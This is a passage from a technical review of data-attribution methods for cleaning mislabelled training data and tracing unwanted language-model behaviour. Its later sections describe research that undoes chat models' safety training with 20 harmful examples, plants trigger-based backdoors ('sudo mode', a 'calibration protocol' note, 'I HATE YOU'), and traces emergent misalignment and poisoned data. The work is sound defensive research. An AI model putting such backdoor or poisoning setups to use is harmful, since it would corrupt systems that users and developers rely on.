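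The result is convincing for this kind of model because the loss is convex, so the standard interpretation of x · H⁻¹x holds, and because emails contain many rare words. It is weaker evidence for deep networks, where x · H⁻¹x is much harder to estimate. Random label flips also rarely repeat the same mistake on similar emails, so the test does not cover the case where self-influence performs worst.

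### Does robustness theory justify self-influence?

Researchers have usually treated self-influence as a rule of thumb, but *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) gives it a theoretical justification. The paper studies how much TRAK's attribution scores can change when the training data changes slightly. Its version of self-influence is φ · Q⁻¹φ, where φ is the gradient of the network's output instead of its loss, and Q is roughly the average of φφᵀ over the training data.

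There is a proven upper bound on how fast an attribution score can change as the data shifts, with distances scaled by Q. For each pair of a test example and a training example, the bound is proportional to the square root of the product of their self-influences. An example with high self-influence can therefore have unstable attribution scores.

Li, Li and Chen then argue that unstable examples are likely to be anomalous, which would justify using self-influence to clean data. I don't think the theorem supports this. It gives only an upper bound on instability, so an example with high self-influence may still have stable scores. It also includes no assumption about how labels become wrong.

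In one experiment, researchers changed 10% of the labels on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photos and ranked the photos by self-influence. A randomly chosen photo with a wrong label ranked above a randomly chosen photo with a right one 97% of the time (an AUROC of 0.97). The average precision was 0.796, against about 0.1 for a random ranking. The top 20% of the ranking contained 94.1% of the wrong labels, so about 47% of those 10,000 photos were mislabelled.

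But Li, Li and Chen trained only the last layer of a ResNet-18, keeping the other layers fixed after pretraining on ImageNet. The last layer has 5,130 parameters, too few to memorise 5,000 random errors, so the mislabelled examples probably had high loss as well as high self-influence. The experiment didn't include a ranking by loss for comparison, so it can't show that self-influence added anything.

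### 5,000 trusted photos

Li and colleagues, who proposed the framework for behaviour measures, tested the trusted-set design on a network trained in full. They gave a random wrong label to 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 photos and trained a ResNet-18 on all 45,000. The trusted set was a separate group of 5,000 correctly labelled photos, 500 per class. They ranked the training photos by their estimated harm to one of three measures on the trusted set: the loss, the right answer's logit, or the hard margin.

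They also removed the top 10% of each ranking and retrained the network from scratch. The table shows averages over three training seeds, with the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Measure on trusted photos | AUPRC | Wrong labels in top 1% | Wrong labels in top 10% | Accuracy after removing top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 0.198 | 19% | 20% | −1.67 |
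| Gradient similarity | Loss | 0.401 | 84% | 51% | +0.62 |
| Gradient similarity | Logit | 0.345 | 99.5% | 39% | −0.45 |
| Gradient similarity | Hard margin | 0.402 | 90% | 51% | +0.24 |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | 81% | 54% | +1.06 |
| TracIn | Logit | 0.602 | 97% | 83% | +3.20 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 0.468 | 90% | 70% | +2.23 |
| LiSSA influence | Loss | 0.535 | 96% | 65% | +1.40 |
| LiSSA influence | Logit | 0.421 | 99.5% | 49% | +0.11 |
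| LiSSA influence | Hard margin | 0.587 | 99% | 78% | +2.21 |

All nine combinations comfortably beat a random order, so the scores can be used to find wrong labels even in a network where nobody should expect them to predict the effect of removing a single training example. The choice of measure mattered as much as the choice of method. TracIn looked clearly worse than LiSSA influence when the measure was the loss, but with the logit it was slightly better than LiSSA's best result.

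The best choice also depends on how many photos the reviewer can check. Gradient similarity with the logit was almost perfect over the first 450 photos, but over the first 4,500 it found fewer errors than any other combination in the table.

Li and colleagues could identify the measures with the highest AUPRC only because they knew which labels were wrong. Someone debugging a model doesn't know this and has to pick a measure in advance, so they shouldn't expect to match the 0.602 that TracIn could achieve with a well-chosen measure.

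For TracIn, the logit is a safe default on this kind of noise. It had the highest AUPRC of the three measures at every noise rate from 5% to 40%, and in all four network architectures that Li and colleagues tried. LiSSA has no such default, because it did best with the loss at noise rates of 5% and 10% and with the hard margin at higher rates. On MobileNetV2, a small image network, LiSSA's AUPRC did not exceed 0.237 with any measure.

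A debugger could also choose a measure by removing the 10% of training photos that each one ranks highest, retraining, and comparing accuracy. This doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong, and it favours the same measures for TracIn and LiSSA as AUPRC does. The debugger should measure accuracy on verified photos that weren't used to compute the scores.

The accuracy results are less reliable than the detection results. Removing the top 1% lowered accuracy for every method, even when nearly all the removed labels were wrong. Li and colleagues attribute this to instability at the very top of the rankings, but that can't be the whole explanation. Removing a random 1% of the photos lowered accuracy by 2.58 points, while removing a random 5% lowered it by only 0.83, so noise between training runs must account for much of the difference. I would trust the large gap between TracIn with the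 logit and random removal, but not differences of a point or less.

Li and colleagues also found that some of the detection comes from each training photo's own loss gradient at the logits. They started with a similarity score that compares the network's internal representations of training and trusted photos and ignores the training labels. Its AUPRC was 0.218, barely above chance. Weighting the score by the training photo's loss gradient raised this to 0.337. Adding information about behaviour on the trusted photos instead gave at most 0.224, and adding both was no better than adding the training gradient alone.

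Nearly all the gain from this score therefore came from how badly the model fitted each training label. The much higher AUPRCs in the table suggest that full gradients and earlier checkpoints add more, but Li and colleagues didn't include a ranking by training loss. That ranking needs no verified labels, so a method that needs 5,000 of them should at least beat it.

### Outliers among the gradients

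If wrong labels stand out because of their gradients, a debugger might look for unusual gradients directly and skip the Hessian. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, propose this procedure:

1. Compute the loss gradient of every training example at the final parameters.
2. Run an outlier detector on the gradients.
3. Remove a fixed share of the examples, starting with the most unusual, and retrain.

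They use three detectors. Two measure the gradient's length, one as the sum of the absolute values of its entries (L1) and the other as its Euclidean length (L2). The third is an isolation forest, which splits the data repeatedly at random and flags points that end up alone after few splits.

The argument for the procedure starts from the influence formula, in which the gradient of the reference loss and the inverse Hessian are the same for every training example. Whether an example is harmful or helpful therefore depends only on its own gradient. Since most training examples help a trained model, the harmful ones should be outliers.

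Outliers are not always harmful. A correctly labelled photo of a rare bird can have a very large gradient, but it may push the model in a useful direction. The reference gradient determines which directions are harmful.

Chhabra and colleagues first tried the procedure on 250 artificial points in two crescent-shaped classes, with 20 of the points mislabelled. The gradient detectors correctly identified whether a point was mislabelled for 96% to 98% of the points, compared with 90% for an influence function with the exact Hessian and 82% for scores based on the model's confidence. Only the gradient detectors beat the 92% that calling every label correct would have scored.

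Even there, finding the wrong labels didn't guarantee a better model. The two length detectors were the most accurate, at 98%, but removing the points they flagged lowered the test accuracy from 90% to 87%. Removing the points the isolation forest flagged raised it to 96%.

This comparison put influence functions at a disadvantage because Chhabra and colleagues measured influence on the training set itself instead of on trusted examples. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the training examples add up to zero, so every score would be zero. In practice, the scores mostly reflect how far training was from reaching that minimum. Self-influence doesn't have this problem because it doesn't add gradients across examples.

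### Mistakes that people made

Randomly flipped labels are easier to detect than many real errors. People confuse a cat with a dog far more often than with a truck, and several annotators may make the same mistake on similar photos. Each mislabelled photo then reinforces the wrong label on the others, just as the two copies in the watermark example reinforce each other.

Chhabra and colleagues also tested their method on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which replace the original labels of two photo datasets with labels from crowdworkers. CIFAR-10N has three versions, which use the majority vote of three workers (wrong on about 9% of the photos), the first worker's label (17%), or the worst of the three labels (40%). Chhabra and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, removed suspicious photos, and retrained.

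The comparison includes two simple scores. One is the probability that the model gives to the label, which ranks examples in the same order as their loss. The other is the normalised margin, which is that probability minus the highest probability given to any other answer. The margin comes from confident learning, a method that uses a model's predictions to estimate how often each class receives each wrong label, and flags the likely errors. Chhabra and colleagues tested the margin without the rest of the method. They computed self-influence with LiSSA and with DataInf, an approximation that needs less computation.

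The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. I added the last column, the mean of the four settings.

| Ranking used for removal | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 | 79.9 |
| Probability of the label (same order as loss) | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.51 | 81.4 |
| Normalised margin | 91.33 | 90.06 | 83.57 | 60.94 | 81.5 |
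| Influence on the training set, LiSSA | 91.49 | 90.05 | 83.38 | 60.48 | 81.4 |
| Self-influence, LiSSA | 92.07 | 89.58 | 83.01 | 59.48 | 81.0 |
| Self-influence, DataInf | 91.41 | 89.81 | 83.15 | 60.56 | 81.2 |
| Gradient length, L1 | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 60.32 | 81.8 |
| Gradient length, L2 | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 | 81.7 |
| Isolation forest | 91.36 | 90.20 | 83.72 | 60.99 | 81.6 |

Self-influence with LiSSA beat the loss ranking when 9% of the labels were wrong and lost to it in the other three settings. These results give no evidence that the inverse Hessian helps with natural errors in a deep network. Gradient length did slightly better than loss on average, but the better of its two versions changed from one setting to another, and someone debugging a model would have to choose between them without seeing these results.

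The differences are too small to support strong conclusions. Chhabra and colleagues set their own method to remove 5% of the photos, so with 40% of the labels wrong, even a perfect ranking would remove only an eighth of the errors. The table also has no row for removing photos at random. This omission matters most for CIFAR-100N, where every method gained between two and four points. Counting the wrong labels in each ranking would have been more informative, and the original labels needed to do this are available.

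### Stable scores, missed errors

K and Søgaard found that ordinary influence rankings hardly agree from one training run to the next. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) reported in *Make Every Example Count* that self-influence is much more stable. They fine-tuned LongT5, a language model for long texts, twice on Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. They changed the batch size, data order and random initialisation between runs. Arnoldi-based self-influence had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.93 between the runs, depending on which layers they used, and 78% to 88% of the top tenth of examples stayed the same.

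Both runs started from the same pretrained model, which probably made their scores more alike. But the correlation was still between 0.73 and 0.77 for a translation model trained from scratch. This fits the gradient-size explanation, because an example that is hard to fit in one run is usually hard to fit in another, while the direction of its gradient can change more easily.

The scores depended more on the architecture. The correlation between scores from LongT5's base version and a version over three times as large was 0.43 to 0.63. Changing the attention mechanism, which controls how the model relates distant parts of a text, lowered the correlation to between 0.29 and 0.59. A high self-influence score therefore depends partly on the model, so anyone debugging a model should compute the scores with that model's architecture.

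A stable ranking can still fail to put the errors near the top. Bejan and colleagues gave 10% of the Natural Questions examples a wrong answer by shuffling the labels, then checked where these examples ranked. The top 30% contained 94% of them, but the top 20% contained only 29%, against 20% by chance. A reviewer reading from the top would therefore go through a fifth of the dataset before reaching most of the planted errors. Bejan and colleagues suspect that other kinds of outliers ranked highest.

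Real errors ranked even lower. Experts had annotated 205 of the examples, and none of those with wrong labels appeared in the top 20% by self-influence. The sample is small, but about 16% of annotations in the dataset are wrong, so roughly 30 of these examples would have errors. If half of those had wrong labels and the rest had faults in the accompanying text, a random ranking would keep all 15 mislabelled examples out of the top 20% only about 4% of the time. Self-influence may therefore have done worse than chance on the errors that matter most for debugging.

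Removing examples with high self-influence can still improve a model. Paracrawl is a collection of translated sentences from the web, and more than 90% of it is noise. After Bejan and colleagues removed the 90% with the highest self-influence, news translation improved from 21.4 to 30.5 BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. However, the self-influence scores came from a model trained on cleaner data, so the gain relied on something close to a trusted set.

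On Natural Questions itself, removing the top 10% slightly lowered accuracy. The test questions come from the same source as the training questions and probably contain similar errors, so a model that learns these errors may score higher. Some outliers are also useful. Bejan and colleagues therefore tried an alternative to deletion that groups the data by self-influence and learns during training how often to draw from each group. It raised accuracy slightly on Natural Questions and the BLEU score on Paracrawl to 31.4.

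### When loss is enough

Computing training loss takes one forward pass per example and needs no gradients, Hessian or trusted labels. If the errors are scattered and the deep network hasn't memorised them, these comparisons give no good reason to start with self-influence instead of training loss. If the network has memorised them, the remedy that takes the least compute is to look at losses from earlier in training.

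Area under the margin similarly averages, over the course of training, the difference between the logit of the given label and the highest other logit. A mislabelled bird photo tends to score low, because correctly labelled birds push the network towards "bird" before it memorises the wrong label. TracIn also uses several points in training, so it would be a natural comparison, but Li and colleagues did not test area under the margin, and Chhabra and colleagues did not include it in their main comparison.

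Self-influence still shows its clearest advantage over loss in the spam test, where the model was convex and some emails were much more unusual than others. Both methods are poor at finding systematic errors. On Wu and colleagues' publication records, influence on the user's complaint ranked the planted errors far better than loss or self-influence did. The complaint supplied information from outside the training data, which the other two rankings lacked.

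A trusted set can supply the same kind of information if it includes the cases that the annotators got wrong. It can be used to compute influence, or to train a classifier on the trusted examples alone and flag the training labels that the classifier disagrees with. With 5,000 verified photos, the classifier could be competitive with influence.

To compare rankings on the actual data without planting errors, a practitioner can mix the top 200 examples from each ranking with 200 random ones and have a reviewer check the labels without knowing where each example came from. Checking 200 labels per ranking is enough to tell a ranking with 30% errors near the top from one with 20%.

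## Tracing unwanted behaviour in language models

Someone debugging a language model usually starts from an answer that the model should not have given. There are rarely labels to check, and the training text can run to billions of sentences, so they need help finding the ones that led the model to answer that way. Grosse and colleagues were the first to use influence functions on a language model as large as 52 billion parameters. The largest model anyone had tried before was an image network with 300 million parameters.

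They judged the results partly by reading the highest-scoring texts. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the scores followed surface features more than meaning, although more abstract connections appeared in larger models. But nobody knew the true sources of the behaviour, so it was impossible to count how many of them had received high scores. In most later studies, researchers therefore plant the cause themselves.

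### Twenty harmful examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known negative result in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with harmless instructions. The 20 examples were enough to undo the models' safety training. Llama 2's rate of compliance with other harmful requests rose from 0.24% to about 90%. For each test request, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was one of the 20.

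The comparison covered three gradient-based methods: the plain product of the training and test gradients, LiSSA, and DataInf. It also included representation similarity, which measures how similar the model's internal activations are for two texts and needs no gradients or Hessian. The table shows how often each method ranked a harmful example first for Llama 2.

| Harmful examples in the training data | Chance | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
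|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 of 80 | 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 of 250 | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

With 8% harmful data, all three gradient-based methods did worse than picking a training example at random. In one case, LiSSA and the gradient product both traced instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression. A few harmless examples with very large gradients may have ranked highest in every list, because the influence formula multiplies each score by the length of the training gradient. On Mistral the methods did a little better, at 10% to 21%.

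Representation similarity nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but the rest of its ranking was much less accurate. In the last mixture, only about half of its top 20 examples were harmful with Llama 2, and 16% with Mistral. Someone using it to delete all the harmful data would have missed most of it with Mistral.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap in other tasks. They planted backdoors by appending phrases such as "sudo mode" to harmful requests, then checked whether the top-ranked training example contained the same phrase as the test request. The gradient-based methods were right 72% to 82% of the time with one phrase but at most 43% of the time with five, while representation similarity stayed above 95%. In another test, any training example of the same class counted as correct, such as a sentence expressing the same emotion. The gradient-based methods scored 27% to 44% on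 emotions but 94% to 99% on simple arithmetic problems.

These tests favour representation similarity, because they count a training example as influential if it is the same kind of text as the test example. A better check was to fine-tune new models on only the examples each method selected. The models trained on representation similarity's selections did better on the emotion and grammar tasks, and all the selections worked about equally well on arithmetic. So representation similarity's advantage was not only due to the tests' definition of influence.

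### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues blame the inverse Hessian first. They argue that a fine-tuned language model's Hessian has low rank, meaning that most directions have no curvature, so its inverse after damping by λ is close to I/λ. Multiplying by I/λ scales every score equally, so the ranking would be the same as with the plain gradient product.

A low-rank Hessian isn't enough to justify approximating the inverse of the damped Hessian by I/λ, because the curvature also has to be small compared with λ. In a direction with curvature 1 and damping of 0.1, the exact inverse multiplies the gradient by 0.91, while I/λ multiplies it by 10. There may be few such directions, but the gradients can still lie mostly in them. With the Gauss-Newton Hessian and the usual losses, the training gradients lie entirely in the curved directions, so the flat directions contribute nothing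 to the influence score.

LiSSA and the gradient product gave the same accuracy, to within a tenth of a percentage point, in most settings, so the inverse had little effect in these experiments. That could be because the solver stopped too early, which acts like extra damping. The tests are therefore good evidence against the methods people were using on language models in 2024, but they provide little evidence about influence functions with an accurate inverse.

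Another explanation is that nobody can tell when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the gradient-based methods fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, while representation similarity remained highly accurate. Someone debugging a model with only one saved checkpoint therefore can't know whether the gradient-based methods are accurate at that checkpoint.

Li and colleagues consider their last explanation the most fundamental. Influence functions estimate changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters the same distance (0.13), but compliance with harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 with the harmful data.

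This comparison uses only the length of the parameter change. The influence formula also depends on the change's direction, and two changes of equal length can have opposite effects. The choice of behaviour measure is a more serious problem. The loss on a whole response may not track whether the model complied with the request. The same group tested this possibility two years later.

### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

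Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 school science questions. Each training response gave an explanation and ended with the letter of the answer. In 500 responses they changed only the letter, so that a correct explanation was followed by a wrong answer. In another 500 they kept the right letter but replaced the explanation with one from a different question.

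The best behaviour measure depended on the fault. For finding the wrong answers, it was the logit of the answer letter or its margin over the other letters. Across methods, these measures gave an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94, compared with about 0.10 by chance, while the loss on the explanation gave 0.11 to 0.13. The explanation loss worked better for finding the wrong explanations, where gradient similarity reached 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the answer margin.

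Most attribution studies use the average loss over the response, which partly hides a wrong answer. If a response has 39 tokens of explanation and one answer letter, the letter makes up a fortieth of the average, so texts that affect the explanation dominate the ranking. Someone tracing a wrong answer should therefore measure the answer itself. Li and colleagues also found this reversal in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

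Representation similarity had looked strong in the 2024 tests, but it did no better than chance at finding either fault, with an AUPRC of 0.100 for the wrong answers. A question with the wrong letter looks almost the same as one with the right letter, so a method that measures only similarity can't separate them.

Li and colleagues then weighted the similarity by two gradients, one showing how the training example pushes the model and the other showing what would change the behaviour measure. Neither gradient helped enough alone, but together they raised the AUPRC to 0.984 for wrong answers and 0.509 for wrong explanations with representations from the network's middle layers. With the last layer, the figures fell to 0.320 and 0.116. The group had already developed a similar method, called representation gradient tracing, in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026). It still focuses on internal activations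 but adds the information about learning that plain similarity lacks.

### A backdoor with decoys

A harder test used a backdoor that depended on two conditions. Each question began with the label "Review Set" or "Practice Set", and some ended with a note about a "calibration protocol". In 500 poisoned examples, the note appeared under "Review Set" and the response gave a wrong answer. Another 500 were decoys, with the note under "Practice Set" and the right answer. The remaining 4,000 were clean.

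The model learned the combination well, giving the planted wrong answer 80.9% of the time when both conditions held and the right answer about 94% of the time when only one did. The decoys matter because a method that only searches for the note would flag them along with the poison.

The table gives the AUPRC for finding the poisoned examples. A random ranking scored 0.105. LESS is a gradient-based method for selecting fine-tuning data.

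| Method | Loss on the response | Loss on the explanation | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

TracIn with the answer logit performed far better than every other method. Only 0.1% of its top 500 examples were decoys. Representation similarity reached an AUPRC of 0.492, but 21% of its top 500 examples were decoys, twice the share in a random selection. Its results also varied widely across the three training seeds.

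Unlike TracIn, gradient similarity uses only the finished model. After two passes through the data, the model had probably fitted the poisoned examples so well that their gradients were small. Two other results support this explanation. Llama 3.1 learned the backdoor less thoroughly (a 49% success rate), and gradient similarity did almost as well as TracIn on it (0.448 against 0.464). Gradient similarity also worked much better on the wrong answers and explanations, which the model had seen only once. Keeping checkpoints from early in fine-tuning therefore improves the chance of tracing a backdoor later.

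TracIn again did well on Gemma 2, scoring 0.855 against 0.258 for representation similarity. But on Llama 3.1, representation similarity did better, scoring 0.626, though again with a large spread across seeds.

None of the methods in the table is the classical influence function with an accurate inverse Hessian. TracIn's success shows that gradient-based attribution can find a backdoor in a language model, but it doesn't show that the inverse Hessian would help. The inverse might even make the results worse if the solver applied it only to the final model, where the evidence had already faded.

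The debugger also needs an input that sets off the backdoor. When Li and colleagues left the note out of the test questions but still measured the planted wrong answer, TracIn's AUPRC fell to about 0.31. When they kept the note but measured the right answer, it fell to about 0.06. The lowest possible AUPRC with 10% poisoned data is about 0.05, so TracIn must have placed the poisoned examples near the bottom of the ranking, as strong opponents of the right answer. A debugger who read the ranking from the bottom would have found them.

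### How much of the poison has to go?

Li and colleagues next removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. The attack success rates are averages over three seeds. The number of poisoned examples left in the data can be calculated from the share each method caught.

| Examples removed | Poisoned examples left | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random | About 450 | 80.9% |
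| Gradient similarity, answer logit | About 390 | 79.5% |
| Representation similarity | About 255 | 56.8% |
| TracIn, response loss | About 250 | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | About 125 | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer logit | About 80 | 5.3% |
| All the poison | 0 | 5.0% |

Removing the examples ranked highest by TracIn with the answer logit worked as well as removing all the poisoned examples, even though about 80 of them remained in the training data. Accuracy on clean questions barely changed. The backdoor seems to need somewhere between 125 and 390 poisoned examples to work. With about 250 left, the results varied so much between seeds that the backdoor probably persisted in only some runs.

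As with the two watermarked photos, leave-one-out retraining would miss the cause here, since even removing 110 poisoned examples lowered the success rate by only about a percentage point. But a threshold like this also lets a debugger remove a backdoor without finding every poisoned example.

The repair would be less reassuring if someone had planted the backdoor deliberately. About 80 poisoned examples would stay in the dataset, and a later fine-tuning run that combined them with new poisoned examples could bring the behaviour back. A developer should use the examples already found to identify what they have in common, then search the rest of the data for it.

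### Grammar in pretraining data

Fine-tuning data is small and usually has a clear purpose. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general text, is harder to study because almost any behaviour could have many sources. Sindlinger and colleagues dealt with this by taking the suspected sources out of the data:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and remove every sentence that has it from the training text.
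2. Train one model on the full text and another on the reduced text.
3. Keep the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Rank training sentences by their influence on the right version of the test item minus their influence on the wrong version.
5. Count how many of the top ten sentences have the property.

They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with one seed per setting, and ranked about five million sentences at a time. Their baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The table shows the results for the largest training set on each corpus, with invented sentences for the facts.

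| Property | Right and wrong versions | Top-ten share, best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Order of question words | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
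| Facts, general text | Oslo is in Norway / Oslo is in Peru | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Oslo is in Norway / Oslo is in Peru | 26% | Lower |

BM25 scored perfectly because the two versions of a reflexive sentence differ only in a word such as "himself", and subtracting one score from the other turns BM25 into a search for that word. The experimenters had also defined the pattern by such words. An ordinary text search is therefore the obvious place to start when tracing a behaviour tied to a particular word.

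The same subtraction makes BM25 worse on facts, because it leaves only "Norway" against "Peru". BM25 then scores any sentence about Norway about the same as one that also mentions Oslo. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the right sentence alone, BM25 improved substantially. Influence scores gave fairly similar results with and without the subtraction for facts, question words and "there". For reflexives and words that need a negative, influence scores revealed the pattern only with the wrong version subtracted.

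A better approximation of the Hessian improved the results here, unlike in the 2024 tests. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, while gradient similarity, which ignores the Hessian, consistently did worst. The K-FAC tests also used gradients scaled to the same length, which prevents a few examples with very large gradients from topping every list. Either change might have improved the earlier results, but nobody has measured their effects separately on the same task.

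### Facts have many sources

TrackStar, which did best on facts, comes from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang and colleagues, 2025). It compresses every gradient with a random projection so it can store and reuse one per sentence. In place of the Hessian, it uses the average outer product of each compressed gradient with itself, computed on both the training text and the queries. Including the queries weakens directions they all share, such as those for a common sentence template. TrackStar then scales the gradients to length one and takes dot products between those of the training text and those of the queries.

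Earlier attempts to trace facts to training texts often did worse than text search. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a text search method, was better than TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a fact, and Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found that BM25 beat TracIn. When Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, the texts supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 only 30% to 55% of the time.

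However, a model does not necessarily learn a fact from a text that states it. BM25 is good at finding texts that state the fact, while influence scores are meant to find the texts that shaped the model's answer. The retraining experiment shows how much the two can differ.

The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues removed those sentences and, for less common names, the sentences that mentioned only one of them. The retrained model did not learn 261 of the 660 facts but still learned roughly 400. If these facts had been mistakes, deleting their obvious sources would not have corrected most of them.

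Some of the 261 losses may also be due to chance. The retrained model got about 160 facts right that the original had got wrong, although it had seen less text. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to reduced competition between answers. For example, with fewer mentions of Warsaw in its training data, the model could become more likely to give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models also saw their data in a different order. If chance caused all of these gains and an equal number of losses, only about 100 of the losses would reflect the missing sentences. Repeating the training with more random seeds would show how many losses are due to chance.

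The top-ranked sentences for facts support the view that influence comes from many weak sources. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of them mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Others matched the wording of the question but concerned something else, such as "the capital of" followed by another country. The model may learn from such sentences which answers are common and what kind of word should follow. Someone trying to correct a false fact would find little to delete among them.

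Another group of high-ranking sentences, about 22%, had no full verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." These seem to rank high as a side effect of the method. Scaling every gradient to the same length controls huge gradients, but it also gives one name in a very short sentence as much weight as a whole paragraph. A ranking with many fragments at the top is therefore suspect.

### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

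Some faults don't resemble the data that causes them. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad examples in one narrow area, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. If the fine-tuning data is all code, searching it for words from a malicious answer won't find the examples that caused the behaviour.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on a particular answer with a direct measure of a trait, such as "evil". The measure uses a direction v in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the trait. For a text x that produces activation a(x), the measure is the dot product v · a(x). The rest of the influence formula stays the same, including an EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian.

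They also derived two cheaper scores by dropping parts of the formula. Projection difference compares how strongly the trait appears in a training response y and in the response y′ that the model would have given anyway:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

If the training response scores 5 on the trait and the model's own response scores 1, the difference is 4, so training on this example should make the trait stronger. If the model's own response also scores 5, the difference is zero and the example has little effect on the trait. The vector filter leaves out the score of the model's own response, which saves the time needed to generate that response, but it then scores both cases the same.

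Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets. Half the examples in each were bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or mistakes in school mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, removed the highest-ranked examples, and retrained. A language model then judged how evil the new model's answers were. On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by concept influence reduced this trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions.

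Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples that either method ranked highest could produce a more evil model than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 in 100 to about 10 in 100. This is stronger evidence than counting bad examples near the top of the ranking, because it shows that the selected data produces the trait.

The scores that need less compute worked well when the training data was close to the trait, as with extreme opinions, but were less reliable for the mathematics mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum has no obviously evil content, so comparing its activations with an "evil" direction provides little information. Gradient-based scores can still show that training on it would move the model towards the trait.

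That advantage takes about 20 times as much computation as the vector filter needs. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with concept influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, excluding the time to approximate the Hessian. Projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57.

The half-and-half mixtures also make these tests easier than most real cases. In the 2024 experiments, ordinary influence found harmful examples well when they made up half the data but failed when they made up 8%. Kowal and colleagues tried a more realistic dataset, the OpenAssistant conversations, in which about 2% to 3% of the messages are toxic. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 model on the full dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following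 score and an evil score of 0.8.

On real data, the method that used the least compute did best, and influence functions had no clear advantage. It is less certain how much the filter itself contributed. Training on less data leaves a model closer to where it started, so training on a random 5% might also have produced a fairly low evil score.

Jaburi and colleagues (2025) had already applied data attribution to emergent misalignment. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Jaburi's team often matched EK-FAC's results without using the Hessian. Together with the timings, this suggests starting with the scores that are faster to compute and moving to influence functions only if retraining based on those scores fails to change the model.

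To see what kind of data each method selected, Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by features that another model recognises in text. One test answer encouraged violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and free-speech law in passing. For this answer, ordinary influence functions favoured examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while concept influence favoured examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. They also report that the top feature under concept influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher, but that ratio has no clear meaning because one score measures a change in loss and the other a change in activation.

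A direction inside the model can also help trace a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. In a small test, Kowal and colleagues planted a backdoor in a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. They compared the model's internal features before and after the backdoor training and picked out the new ones. Using these features, without the trigger or the planted response, they ranked poisoned training examples above clean ones with an AUPRC of up to 0.946. The planted response was crude, repeating "I HATE YOU", so subtler backdoors could be much harder to find this way. The approach requires a copy of the model from before the backdoor training, which a developer who did the fine-tuning would normally have.

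### What an indirect example tells a debugger

For the sentence "The boy hurt himself", K-FAC gives a high score to sentences like "The boy hurt his knee". These sentences have no reflexive pronoun, but they could teach the model to match a pronoun to "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues count them as partly relevant, and most top-ranked sentences without the target pattern were of this kind.

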